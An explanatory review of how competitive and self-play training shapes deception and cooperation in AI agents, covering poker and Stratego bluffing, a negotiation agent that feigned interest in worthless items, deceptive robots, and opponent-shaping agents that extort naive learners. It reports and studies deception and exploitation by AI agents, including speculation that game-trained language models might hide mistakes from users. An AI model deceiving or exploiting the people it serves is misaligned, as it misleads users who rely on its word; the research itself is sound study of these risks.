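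Calling risks B to win P + B. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, the caller's average gain from calling is

q(P + B) − (1 − q)B

Folding gains nothing, so the caller is indifferent between the two when this equals zero:

q = B/(P + 2B) = 1/3

If a bettor never bluffs, every bet reveals a winning hand, so the caller always folds and the bettor wins the pot of 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If the bettor bets every hand, the caller always calls, and the bettor wins 2 half the time and loses 1 the other half, which also averages 0.5. But a bettor who bets every winning hand and half the losing ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff, averages 0.75 whatever the caller does.

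The caller's best strategy is to call half the time. Bluffs then win 1 as often as they lose 1, so they earn nothing on average. The extra profit comes from the winning hands, because the caller can no longer safely fold to every bet.

Self-play can push a policy towards this mixture even with no reward for deceiving. If the policy never bluffs, its copy learns to fold, so bluffs start to win. The policy then bluffs more, and if it does so too often, its copy learns to call and bluffs start to lose.

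### Two definitions of deception

On a strict definition, deception means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that computer scientists have had to widen this definition to cover machines that have no beliefs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a behavioural definition, in which a system can deceive if its outputs "systematically misrepresent information when doing so provides some advantage".

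A poker bluff meets the behavioural definition because it moves the caller's estimate in the wrong direction. In the example above, a bet raises the caller's estimate of the probability that the bettor has a winning hand from a half to two thirds, even when the bettor is bluffing. The case is unusual because a caller who knows the bettor's strategy has the odds exactly right, and the best bluffing strategy works even against that caller.

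A bluff meets the strict definition if the player intends to make an opponent believe something false. A person may well intend this, but a program may only have learned how often to bet with each hand.

### Poker programs

The program Libratus beat champion players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, its training needed no expert knowledge of poker. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, a self-play method that adds up how much better each alternative to a decision would have done. This total is called regret, and the program chooses alternatives with higher regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies used during training approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in poker includes bluffs. Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game, then worked out the later betting rounds in more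 detail during play.

*AI Finds A Way* reports that Libratus made "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time. One reason such bets can be useful is that a larger bet supports a larger share of bluffs. By the formula above, that share is one in four for a bet of half the pot and two in five for a bet of twice the pot.

A later program, Pluribus, played against five professionals at once. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes a hand in which Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and the other players folded. The bet meets the behavioural definition, but it isn't evidence that Pluribus intended to create a false belief, since a program can choose the same bet by comparing the payoffs of its options.

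### Stratego

Stratego hides far more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Higher-ranked pieces beat lower ones, except that the weak spy beats the top piece, the 10, if it attacks first. Players see where the opposing pieces stand, but learn a piece's rank only when it fights.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game from scratch by self-play. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they kept it from cycling between strategies. If π(a) is the probability the policy gives to an action and πᵣ(a) is the probability under a reference policy, taking the action changes the player's reward by

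−η log(π(a)/πᵣ(a))

and the opponent's by the opposite amount, with η setting the strength. This discourages the policy from rushing towards whatever beats its current opponent. Once training settles, the new policy becomes the reference and the process repeats. In small games, these repetitions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffs with matches against people:

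- It chased an 8 with a lowly scout, as if the scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the scout with the spy and lost the spy.
- It moved its real 10 in a way that suggested a weaker piece. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it.
- It brought a scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would bring a spy. This helped it to capture a 5 a few moves later.

DeepNash also passed up gains to keep information hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it never considered the move, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* calls this kind of deception "hiding the true", as opposed to "showing the false".

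Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer naturally would. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent, so the matches don't show that it meets the strict definition. The examples are also selected, with no count of how often such moves occur. A policy that moved its scouts and its 10 in similar ways would produce the first two bluffs without aiming at either, because the opponent would sometimes overestimate a piece's rank and sometimes underestimate it.

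DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and ranked third there. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results overstated its strength because most players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

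Ataraxos is the first program to play Stratego better than any human. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Its training took about 163 million games of self-play and cost less than $8,000. One network proposes moves and another estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays the game forward from each, and shifts probability towards the moves that turn out best.

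Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so its bluffs did not depend on surprise. Twenty games against one person are still a weaker test than training an adversary to beat Ataraxos, the method that exposed weaknesses in KataGo.

Players who studied the games found that Ataraxos moves its pieces in ways that make their ranks unusually hard to read. It uses some bluffs less often than people do and tries others that people consider far too risky. The players also found some of its gambles arrogant, and some considered it rude for stalling and pestering its opponent when behind. These impressions, like those of AlphaZero's sacrifices, are not evidence of the agent's character.

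Randomness also mattered during training. When Sokota and colleagues let the policy lose it too quickly, the policy improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The same methods worked in Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game Barrage series, against three players who had each won two world championships.

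The network that estimates hidden pieces gives Ataraxos something like beliefs about its opponent's pieces. The strict definition also requires an aim concerning what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces. Nothing in the design represents those beliefs explicitly, although the network that chooses moves may do so implicitly.

### Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

*AI Deception*, citing a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, states that AlphaStar learned to feint in StarCraft II by sending forces to an area it did not intend to attack, as a distraction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats the claim. The main text of the primary AlphaStar paper, by Vinyals and colleagues, does not mention feints or measure deception.

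Feints would be useful in StarCraft, where players see only part of the map, and AlphaStar may well have made them. But when its troops marched towards a base and then turned away, AlphaStar might also have changed its plan. One way to tell the difference is to check whether it made these movements more often when the opponent could see the troops.

Even if AlphaStar's feints were confirmed, they would not show that competition had produced them, because its training kept it close to human play and people feint too. *AI Deception* also says that the ability to feint helped AlphaStar reach its high rank, but the rank reflects all of its skills together.

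### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), the agents could mislead in words. Two negotiators had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each, but they valued the individual items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. This made it a mixed-motive game, since both preferred almost any deal to none.

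The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then rewarded it for its own score in conversations with a fixed copy of the imitation model. They call this self-play, but only one side learned, because the agents drifted away from human language when both did. The strongest version also planned ahead. For each turn, it drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

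In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to this agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. It first asked for the hats and the books. When its human partner refused, it asked for only the hats and offered the rest, so giving up the books looked like a concession. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

Lewis and colleagues write that their models "learnt to deceive" without any human design. They report numerous cases but do not say how often it happened. This meets the behavioural definition of deception if the agent's requests misrepresented what it valued and this improved its deals. But an agent that always opened by asking for nearly everything would sometimes ask for items that were worthless to it, without singling them out. A stronger test would compare how often the trained agent and the imitation model ask for such items, and check whether doing so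 raises their scores.

This agent comes closer to the strict definition than DeepNash because it chose messages for their predicted effect on a partner. However, it predicted the partner's words, which it could do without representing what the partner believed.

The agent also learned a cruder false signal. It would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human conversations, these phrases usually came at the end, so the agent probably predicted that its partner would accept whatever followed. People found this frustrating. The planning agent's hard bargaining partly exploited one weak, unchanging partner. It scored 8.3 to 4.2 against the imitation model, but only 4.6 to 4.2 against people, who often walked away. In negotiations with people, it reached a deal 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for the imitation model.

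The origin of such tactics can be harder to determine in later uses of the game. *IB-RL* (2026) instructs its agents to "concede low-value items strategically", so their well-timed concessions may come from the prompt.

### Robots that misdirect and conceal

Experiments with evolved robots give clearer evidence about causes because the researchers varied the conditions. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Robots could also emit blue light that others could see, and doing so did not lower their score. At most eight robots fitted around the food,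 so a robot that attracted others to it could be crowded out.

Each robot's controller was a network with only 30 connections, which its genes determined. The researchers evolved 100 colonies over 500 generations, and repeated this 20 times under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether colonies consisted of clones or unrelated robots, and whether selection kept the best fifth of individual robots or all the robots from the best fifth of colonies.

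Under three of the four conditions, the robots evolved useful signals and collected more food than robots whose lights the researchers had disabled. Clones under colony selection, for example, evolved to signal near the food in 12 of 20 runs and near the poison in the other eight. In the fourth condition, which combined unrelated robots with individual selection, the robots did worse than those with disabled lights. They tended to emit light far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light.

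Floreano and colleagues suggest that this began by accident. Early robots emitted blue light at random, and because they gathered at the food, the area around it was brighter. Attraction to blue light therefore helped robots find food, and later robots could draw rivals away by lighting up elsewhere. This was deception by the behavioural definition, but the strict definition hardly applies to a network of 30 connections that links sensors directly to wheels and a lamp.

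Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked this process across generations in unrelated robots under individual selection. The robots' light was most informative at generation 16. Selection then favoured robots that emitted less light near the food, and from about generation 52 the robots were reliably less likely to light up there than near the poison. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food.

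But 11.2 per cent still did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so revealing the food's location did a robot less harm. Selection against signalling therefore weakened before it had removed all the information. On average, robots remained slightly attracted to blue light to the end, which suggests that the light was still a weak sign of food. Unlike the 2007 robots, which also gave false signals, these robots mostly concealed information.

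### When signals stay honest

Agents that share a goal gain nothing by misleading one another. Sokota and colleagues also used their Stratego methods to train agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and give hints. Pairs scored a perfect 25 in 77.5 per cent of games. This shows that the same methods can train agents to conceal information in one game and to convey it in another where the payoffs favour that. It isn't evidence that the agents learned honesty, because Hanabi's rules forbid false hints.

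In Floreano and colleagues' experiments, even unrelated robots evolved useful signals when selection acted on whole colonies. Each colony survived or died out as a unit, so its robots shared an interest.

Relatedness has a similar effect. If a signal costs the sender c and brings the others a total benefit b, selection favours it when

rb > c

where r is the average relatedness between them. In Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, the researchers tested five values of r from 0 to 1, with 30 runs each. They scored reliability from 0, if the light gave no clue to the food's direction, to 1, if it always did. Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did the robots' performance. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, which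 suggests that signalling caused the difference.

Two copies of DeepNash bluff each other, even though they are as closely related as two clones, because zero-sum self-play counts one copy's success as the other's loss. By contrast, an evolved robot that guides its clone to food helps to spread the genes they share.

A cost to lying can also keep signals honest. If a lie gains g, and others discover it with probability p and impose a cost f, lying pays only when

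g > pf

Mitri and colleagues also ran a version in which robots lost 0.04 points for each time step they emitted light, and found similar links between relatedness, reliability and performance. But the penalty was the same for true and false signals, so this did not test the effect of a larger penalty for false signals than for true ones.

Repeated dealings can create the cost f, because a partner who discovers a lie may refuse to cooperate in future. Floreano and colleagues mention reciprocity as a likely reason why unrelated humans communicate honestly, but their experiments could not test this because the robots could not recognise individuals. Repetition alone is not enough, since poker players who meet over thousands of hands still bluff. Poker is a zero-sum game, so they have no future cooperation to lose.

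### A bluff and a readiness to mislead

Very simple systems can behave deceptively. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of behaviour in animals and machines, therefore proposes comparing how complex the deception is or how little it depends on context. By this measure, every agent described here is limited, because the robots could mislead only with a lamp, the Stratego programs only with moves, and the negotiators only about books, hats and balls.

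A learned bluff is a response to particular payoffs, whereas a general disposition to mislead could take forms the agent had never practised. An agent that keeps bluffing when this no longer helps it win does not necessarily have this disposition, because a poker policy that had stopped learning would do the same. Bluffing an opponent who expects it is also not good evidence of how the agent treats people who rely on its word.

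Researchers could test the negotiators by giving both sides the same reward and letting a partner ask what each item was worth. An agent that still misstated its values would be misleading a partner whose interests matched its own, although it might only be repeating phrases it learned in the old game. Language models trained on competitive games allow a broader test, because they can make false statements about almost anything. If a model became more likely to conceal its mistakes from a user after poker training, its bluffing would have spread beyond the game.

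## When competition produces cooperation, and with whom

A player who cheats in a mixed-motive game, unlike one who bluffs in poker, may lose a willing partner, so training for a high score can favour agents that cooperate. But this happens under narrower conditions than the theory first suggests, and an agent that cooperates with some partners may exploit others.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

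Suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, as confessing did for the two suspects.

Now suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability δ. One strategy, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. If both players use it, each expects a total of

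3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects in the first round gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. At that threshold the game lasts only two rounds on average, so players can sustain cooperation even when they expect a short game.

Milder retaliation needs a longer time horizon to deter defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a player who defects can restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of punishment. Defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 + 0δ over two rounds, where δ is the weight given to the next round's payoff, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both. Tit-for-tat therefore deters this defection only if δ ≥ 2/3.

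The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If the players knew, they would defect in that round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Defecting in every round is also stable at any value of δ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who always defects. The theory therefore shows that cooperation can last once both players have adopted it, but not that learning agents will adopt it.

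### Why independent learners still defect

Learning agents usually don't come to cooperate, even when cooperation would be stable. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of "naive learners", each of which treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Each agent received −1 a round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable when the discount factor, the weight an agent gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least one half. It was 0.96, yet over 50 runs the agents averaged −1.98 a round, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

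Early in training, neither agent responds much to the other's past moves. Defecting therefore brings an immediate gain and no later punishment, so each update makes defection more likely. Soon both agents defect most of the time, and an agent that cooperates alone loses points. Since the agents have never played a partner that rewards cooperation, they don't learn to reward it themselves.

Language models start out more cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open models on the repeated dilemma, disguised by labelling its actions A and B, and on two games about dividing items. In all three games, average rewards settled at the level agents get when both act greedily.

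### Kinship and shared rewards

The simplest remedy is to share the rewards. If each player receives the average of the two scores, each gets 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when one defects and 1 when both defect. Each player then scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Cooperating can be an agent's better choice even when it values its partner's points less than its own. If it values them at r times its own, cooperating is better against a defector when 5r > 1 + r, or r > 1/4, and against a cooperator when 3 + 3r > 5, or r > 2/3.

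This r plays the same role as relatedness did among the signalling robots. A commenter under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's example of a rare gene that makes its carrier rescue a drowning child at a one-in-ten risk of death. The carrier's own child or sibling has an even chance of having the gene too, so rescuing them saves five copies of the gene for each one lost. For a grandchild the ratio is two and a half to one, and for a first cousin's child rescues lose more copies than they save.

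Two copies of a network can share parameters and still compete, as DeepNash did when it bluffed against itself. Ordinary self-play credits each copy only with its own result, so the copies can learn to defect against each other. If a program instead selected policies by how well they scored when paired with their own copies, cooperators would earn 3 a round and defectors 1, and cooperation would spread. The capture-the-flag agents became good partners under a similar rule, since teammates won or lost together.

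Shared rewards have their own problems. An agent may collect its share while its teammates do the work. And if an agent has trained only with cooperators, its designers can't be confident about what it will do when a partner cheats.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Another approach is to leave each agent its own score but make unequal scores unpleasant. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to explain human behaviour. With N agents, agent i trains on

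rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is the reward from the game and the sums run over the other agents. The term with α penalises an agent for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The term with β penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt. The comparisons use a running total of recent rewards in which older ones gradually fade. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

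For example, suppose one of five agents has recently earned 10 points and the other four have earned 6 each. An envy penalty would take 5/4 × 4 = 5 points from an agent in the group of four, and a guilt penalty would take 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 points from the leader.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties, guilt and envy, separately in groups of five agents, in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Ordinary agents failed to keep the water clean. In groups where all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned. Cleaning reduces guilt quickly because it creates apples for others to eat. Envy didn't help, since fining an agent that doesn't clean doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

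Harvest resembles the shared-stock game of Perolat and colleagues, except that the agents' beam fines its target instead of removing it. Guilt helped only a little, while envy helped far more. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined those who took too many apples. With α = 5, the envious agent gained about 1.25 points of reward for every point that a richer neighbour lost. This motive, which is close to spite, protected the food supply in this game, although the group lost much of its reward to fines.

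When the researchers delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared. Overharvesting brings immediate reward but does its damage much later, so the connection is hard to learn by trial and error. A prompt penalty removes the need to learn it.

The guilty agents were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup needed a group made up mostly of them. The researchers also built both motives into the reward, which left open whether selection alone could produce them.

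### Not knowing who is a friend

Bowen Baker, lead author on the hide-and-seek paper, looked for a way to train agents that cooperate but don't let cheats exploit them. An agent that trains against a fixed tit-for-tat player learns to cooperate. If it sometimes faces a constant defector instead, it learns to do what its opponent does. Ordinary self-play doesn't supply this variety, because all the agents soon defect.

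Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, produced cooperation by changing the agents' relationships from game to game. At the start of each episode, the program divides the agents into random groups, some containing a single agent. Within each group, it draws random weights that determine how much of each member's reward the others receive. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and some agents get better information than others. An agent that can't tell whether another shares its rewards has to judge by the other's behavior.

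For testing, Baker removed all reward sharing and told the agents so. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90 per cent chance of another round, agents trained only on their own scores always defected. Agents trained with the random relationships cooperated with one another, and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had learned reciprocity that continued without shared rewards. This is limited evidence of a lasting disposition, since the agents played the same game as in training, where some episodes had almost no sharing.

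Cooperation required unequal information. When both agents received the same noisy signal, they ended up defecting. Reciprocity never appeared under the most common way to train teams, which uses equal sharing inside fixed-strength teams and no uncertainty.

In a version with three agents, an agent that had only watched another agent play usually treated that agent according to its record. This is indirect reciprocity, which requires agents to remember reputations. Their memory was unreliable over longer sequences, but it improved when they met more past versions of one another during training.

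Baker also tested whether agents would form alliances. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, two players who choose each other get 2 points each. A player whose choice is not returned loses 2, while the player it chose gains 1, which tempts players to abandon their partners. Five selfish agents formed no teams. Agents trained with random relationships formed pairs that often lasted the whole game.

Oasis, a physical survival game, has three agents and enough food for two. Selfish agents all fought and died about equally often. After training with random relationships, the agents died less often, but in some versions one agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths because the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. Their cooperation raised the average reward and consisted largely of fighting the third agent together.

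### Shaping what an opponent learns

Baker changed the rewards during training. Foerster and colleagues instead changed how agents learn from their own rewards. In their method, LOLA, an agent takes into account that its opponent is learning too. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the scores they can expect. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to raise

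V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, the direction in θ₂ that most increases V₂, scaled by a step size η. Since V₂ depends on both policies, agent 1 can influence that step. If agent 1 reciprocates both cooperation and defection, the opponent's next step moves it towards cooperating, which benefits agent 1. Methods of this kind are called opponent shaping.

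Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way*, this surprised the researchers. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipated LOLA's own learning step. This agent gained nothing against LOLA, which suggested there would be no arms race of ever more farsighted learners.

Results from a stronger method soon weakened that conclusion. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) treated each whole game as one move in a longer game, during which the opponent learns. Their agent, M-FOS, chooses a new policy after every game and trains to maximise its total score over 100 games. The table gives average scores in the same repeated dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection scores −2.

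| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and defection. The naive learner did worse than it would have if both had always defected. Lu and colleagues tried two optimisation methods, and only one found the strategy that beat LOLA, so failing to find such a strategy is weak evidence that none exists.

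Extortion has a precise meaning here. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can force the two scores into a fixed relationship,

s₁ − P = χ (s₂ − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is greater than 1. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, take χ = 3. If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives it 3.73 points a round and the victim 1.91. The victim still does better than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, so a learner that cares only about its own score keeps cooperating.

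M-FOS agents learn to cooperate with each other when they train first against naive learners and then increasingly against other M-FOS agents. LOLA agents cooperate with each other less reliably. *COLA* (2022) attributes this to LOLA's assumption that its opponent is naive, which is false when the opponent is another LOLA agent. In the game of Chicken, where two players drive at each other and both lose 100 points if neither swerves, Lu and colleagues found that LOLA drove straight to try to make its opponent swerve. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points.

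*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why shaping can lead to cooperation. An agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it, which teaches the agent to draw cooperation out of others. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating. For this to work, agents in the population must meet both naive learners and agents like themselves.

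In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on agents that adapt within a single game of 100 rounds, much as a language model adapts to its prompt. Agents that spent half their games against one another and half against simple programs with random strategies learned to cooperate. Agents that trained without the simple programs defected, and so did agents that were told whom they were facing, since neither group had a reason to learn to adapt. The researchers also built up the process in stages. A new agent learned to extort one that adapted, and then two extorting agents trained against each other until they cooperated.

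Language models can shape opponents too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, against a copy that learned naively. In one game, two naive copies scored 1 point each per round, while the shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In another, where two hunters do best by going after a stag together, shaping raised both players' scores from 1.30 to 3.96. Whether the shaper exploited its opponent or coordinated with it depended on which earned the shaper more points.

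Piche and colleagues used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to train language models that are harder to exploit. The method reinforces actions that help an agent's partner when recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and does the reverse when they have gone badly. The resulting models cooperated, punished greedy players, and withstood an opponent that trained against them.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, show most clearly how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its partner. They had a program search for a learning rule that would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. By the end of its games with a naive learner, the agent using this rule cooperated in 16.4 per cent of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. Two agents using the rule cooperated in 99.8 per cent. Agents whose rules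 came from separate training runs also cooperated with each other, so they didn't need to be exact copies. But 40 per cent of the training was self-play in which both agents received the average of their scores, which gave each agent a stake in its copy's score that it didn't have in the naive learner's.

### Cooking and diplomacy with people

An agent's success with copies of itself or with naive learners is weak evidence of how it will treat people, who are neither. Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup, so they have no conflict of interest.

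Agents trained by self-play scored highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner that moved exactly as they would. Agents trained beside a model of human play, built from recorded games, generally did better with people.

Self-play had nevertheless produced programs that beat people at Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference to the payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy. In a shared task, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players.

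Besides human data, another remedy is a more varied set of training partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained a group of self-play agents from different random starting points and saved copies from the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them. The early copies were clumsy, so the new agent had to learn to help partners that made mistakes. It did better with people than both ordinary self-play agents and an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred working with it.

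Diplomacy adds conflict to cooperation. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War and write their orders in secret. A player can rarely advance without another's support, but any ally may betray them. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent to play Diplomacy without any human data. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, the method produced superhuman play. In the seven-player game, the agent settled on a style of play that was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. A group of Diplomacy players can settle on any of several stable sets of conventions, and nothing in self-play steers an agent toward the one people use. This failure can occur without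 any hostility between the agents.

The following year, a team again led by Bakhtin tied the agent to human play with a penalty like AlphaStar's, which grew as the agent's choices departed from those of a model of human players. The weaker the penalty, the more readily the agent departed from human habits for a higher reward. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the new agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Training on human conventions had made the agent better at winning among people, which in Diplomacy includes choosing when to support them and when to attack them.

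### Would honesty reach people?

Readers of *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* disagreed about whether training among rivals would also produce honesty. One, who had pointed out that human honesty arose this way, was inclined to be optimistic. Another replied that honesty evolved because it benefited groups once their members could make commitments or penalize lying. Agents that develop together might come under the same pressure to be honest with one another. But when AIs deal with people, this reader thought, deception will "almost certainly outperform" honesty, and it may do so even among AIs, because nothing selects for successful groups. The first reader then asked whether the worry was that AIs could become honest with other AIs but not with humans.

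The second reader is right that the pressure is local, but it doesn't have to come from selection between groups. Grim trigger sustains cooperation between two selfish players if each can detect and punish a betrayal. In experiments, M-FOS and the rule that Lee and colleagues discovered both cooperated with their equals but exploited learners that adapted without accounting for the exploitation, which supports the worry about outsiders. A user who can't check an agent's statements, or who deals with it only once, is in a similarly weak position.

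Designers can partly choose whom an agent learns to cooperate with. Training with partners modelled on human play improved cooperation with people in Overcooked, and human conventions did the same for the Diplomacy agent. An agent might likewise learn to be honest with people if its training included people, or good models of them, who could detect and penalise its lies. Neither game can show whether this would work, because players in Overcooked and no-press Diplomacy could not send each other messages.

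## Language models trained to compete

Unlike the agents in Overcooked and no-press Diplomacy, language models can write almost anything, including lies. They also start competitive training with habits learned from human writing, and often from further training as assistants. DeepNash and the hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, began from scratch.

Researchers apply self-play to a language model by treating each written reply as one action. A prompt describes the rules, the current position and the model's role. The model writes its reasoning and a move, the game program carries out the move, and the same model then receives a prompt for the other side. Training makes replies that led to a win more likely.

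The starting habits matter because training a model only on its own replies can't reinforce behaviour it never produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes a model's earlier safety training as a filter on what it explores. But if a model lies about a product even once in a hundred replies, and those replies tend to win, training can make the lies common.

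### SPIRAL and its three games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards but still rewards bluffing) and a simple negotiation game. Players receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end of the game. This scoring makes the negotiation zero-sum. In the negotiations over books, hats and balls, both sides could gain from a good deal, but here a deal that helps both players equally gives neither any reward.

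Some roles are easier than others. The player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, for example, so the program keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game. After a game with result R, it updates the average and calculates how far the result differed from it:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

Training makes a player's replies more probable if A, the player's result minus the average result for that position, is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a win counts as 1, and the average is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. A is then 0.6 when the first player wins and 1.4 when the second player wins, so the harder win has more influence on training. Without separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their score in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

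The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The middle column is for models that instead learned to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
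| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions or reasoning at length. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4. The game can't teach graduate-level science, so self-play probably drew out skills that the base models already had, such as working through a problem case by case. Liu and colleagues found case-by-case reasoning about as often in the trained model's mathematics as in its games.

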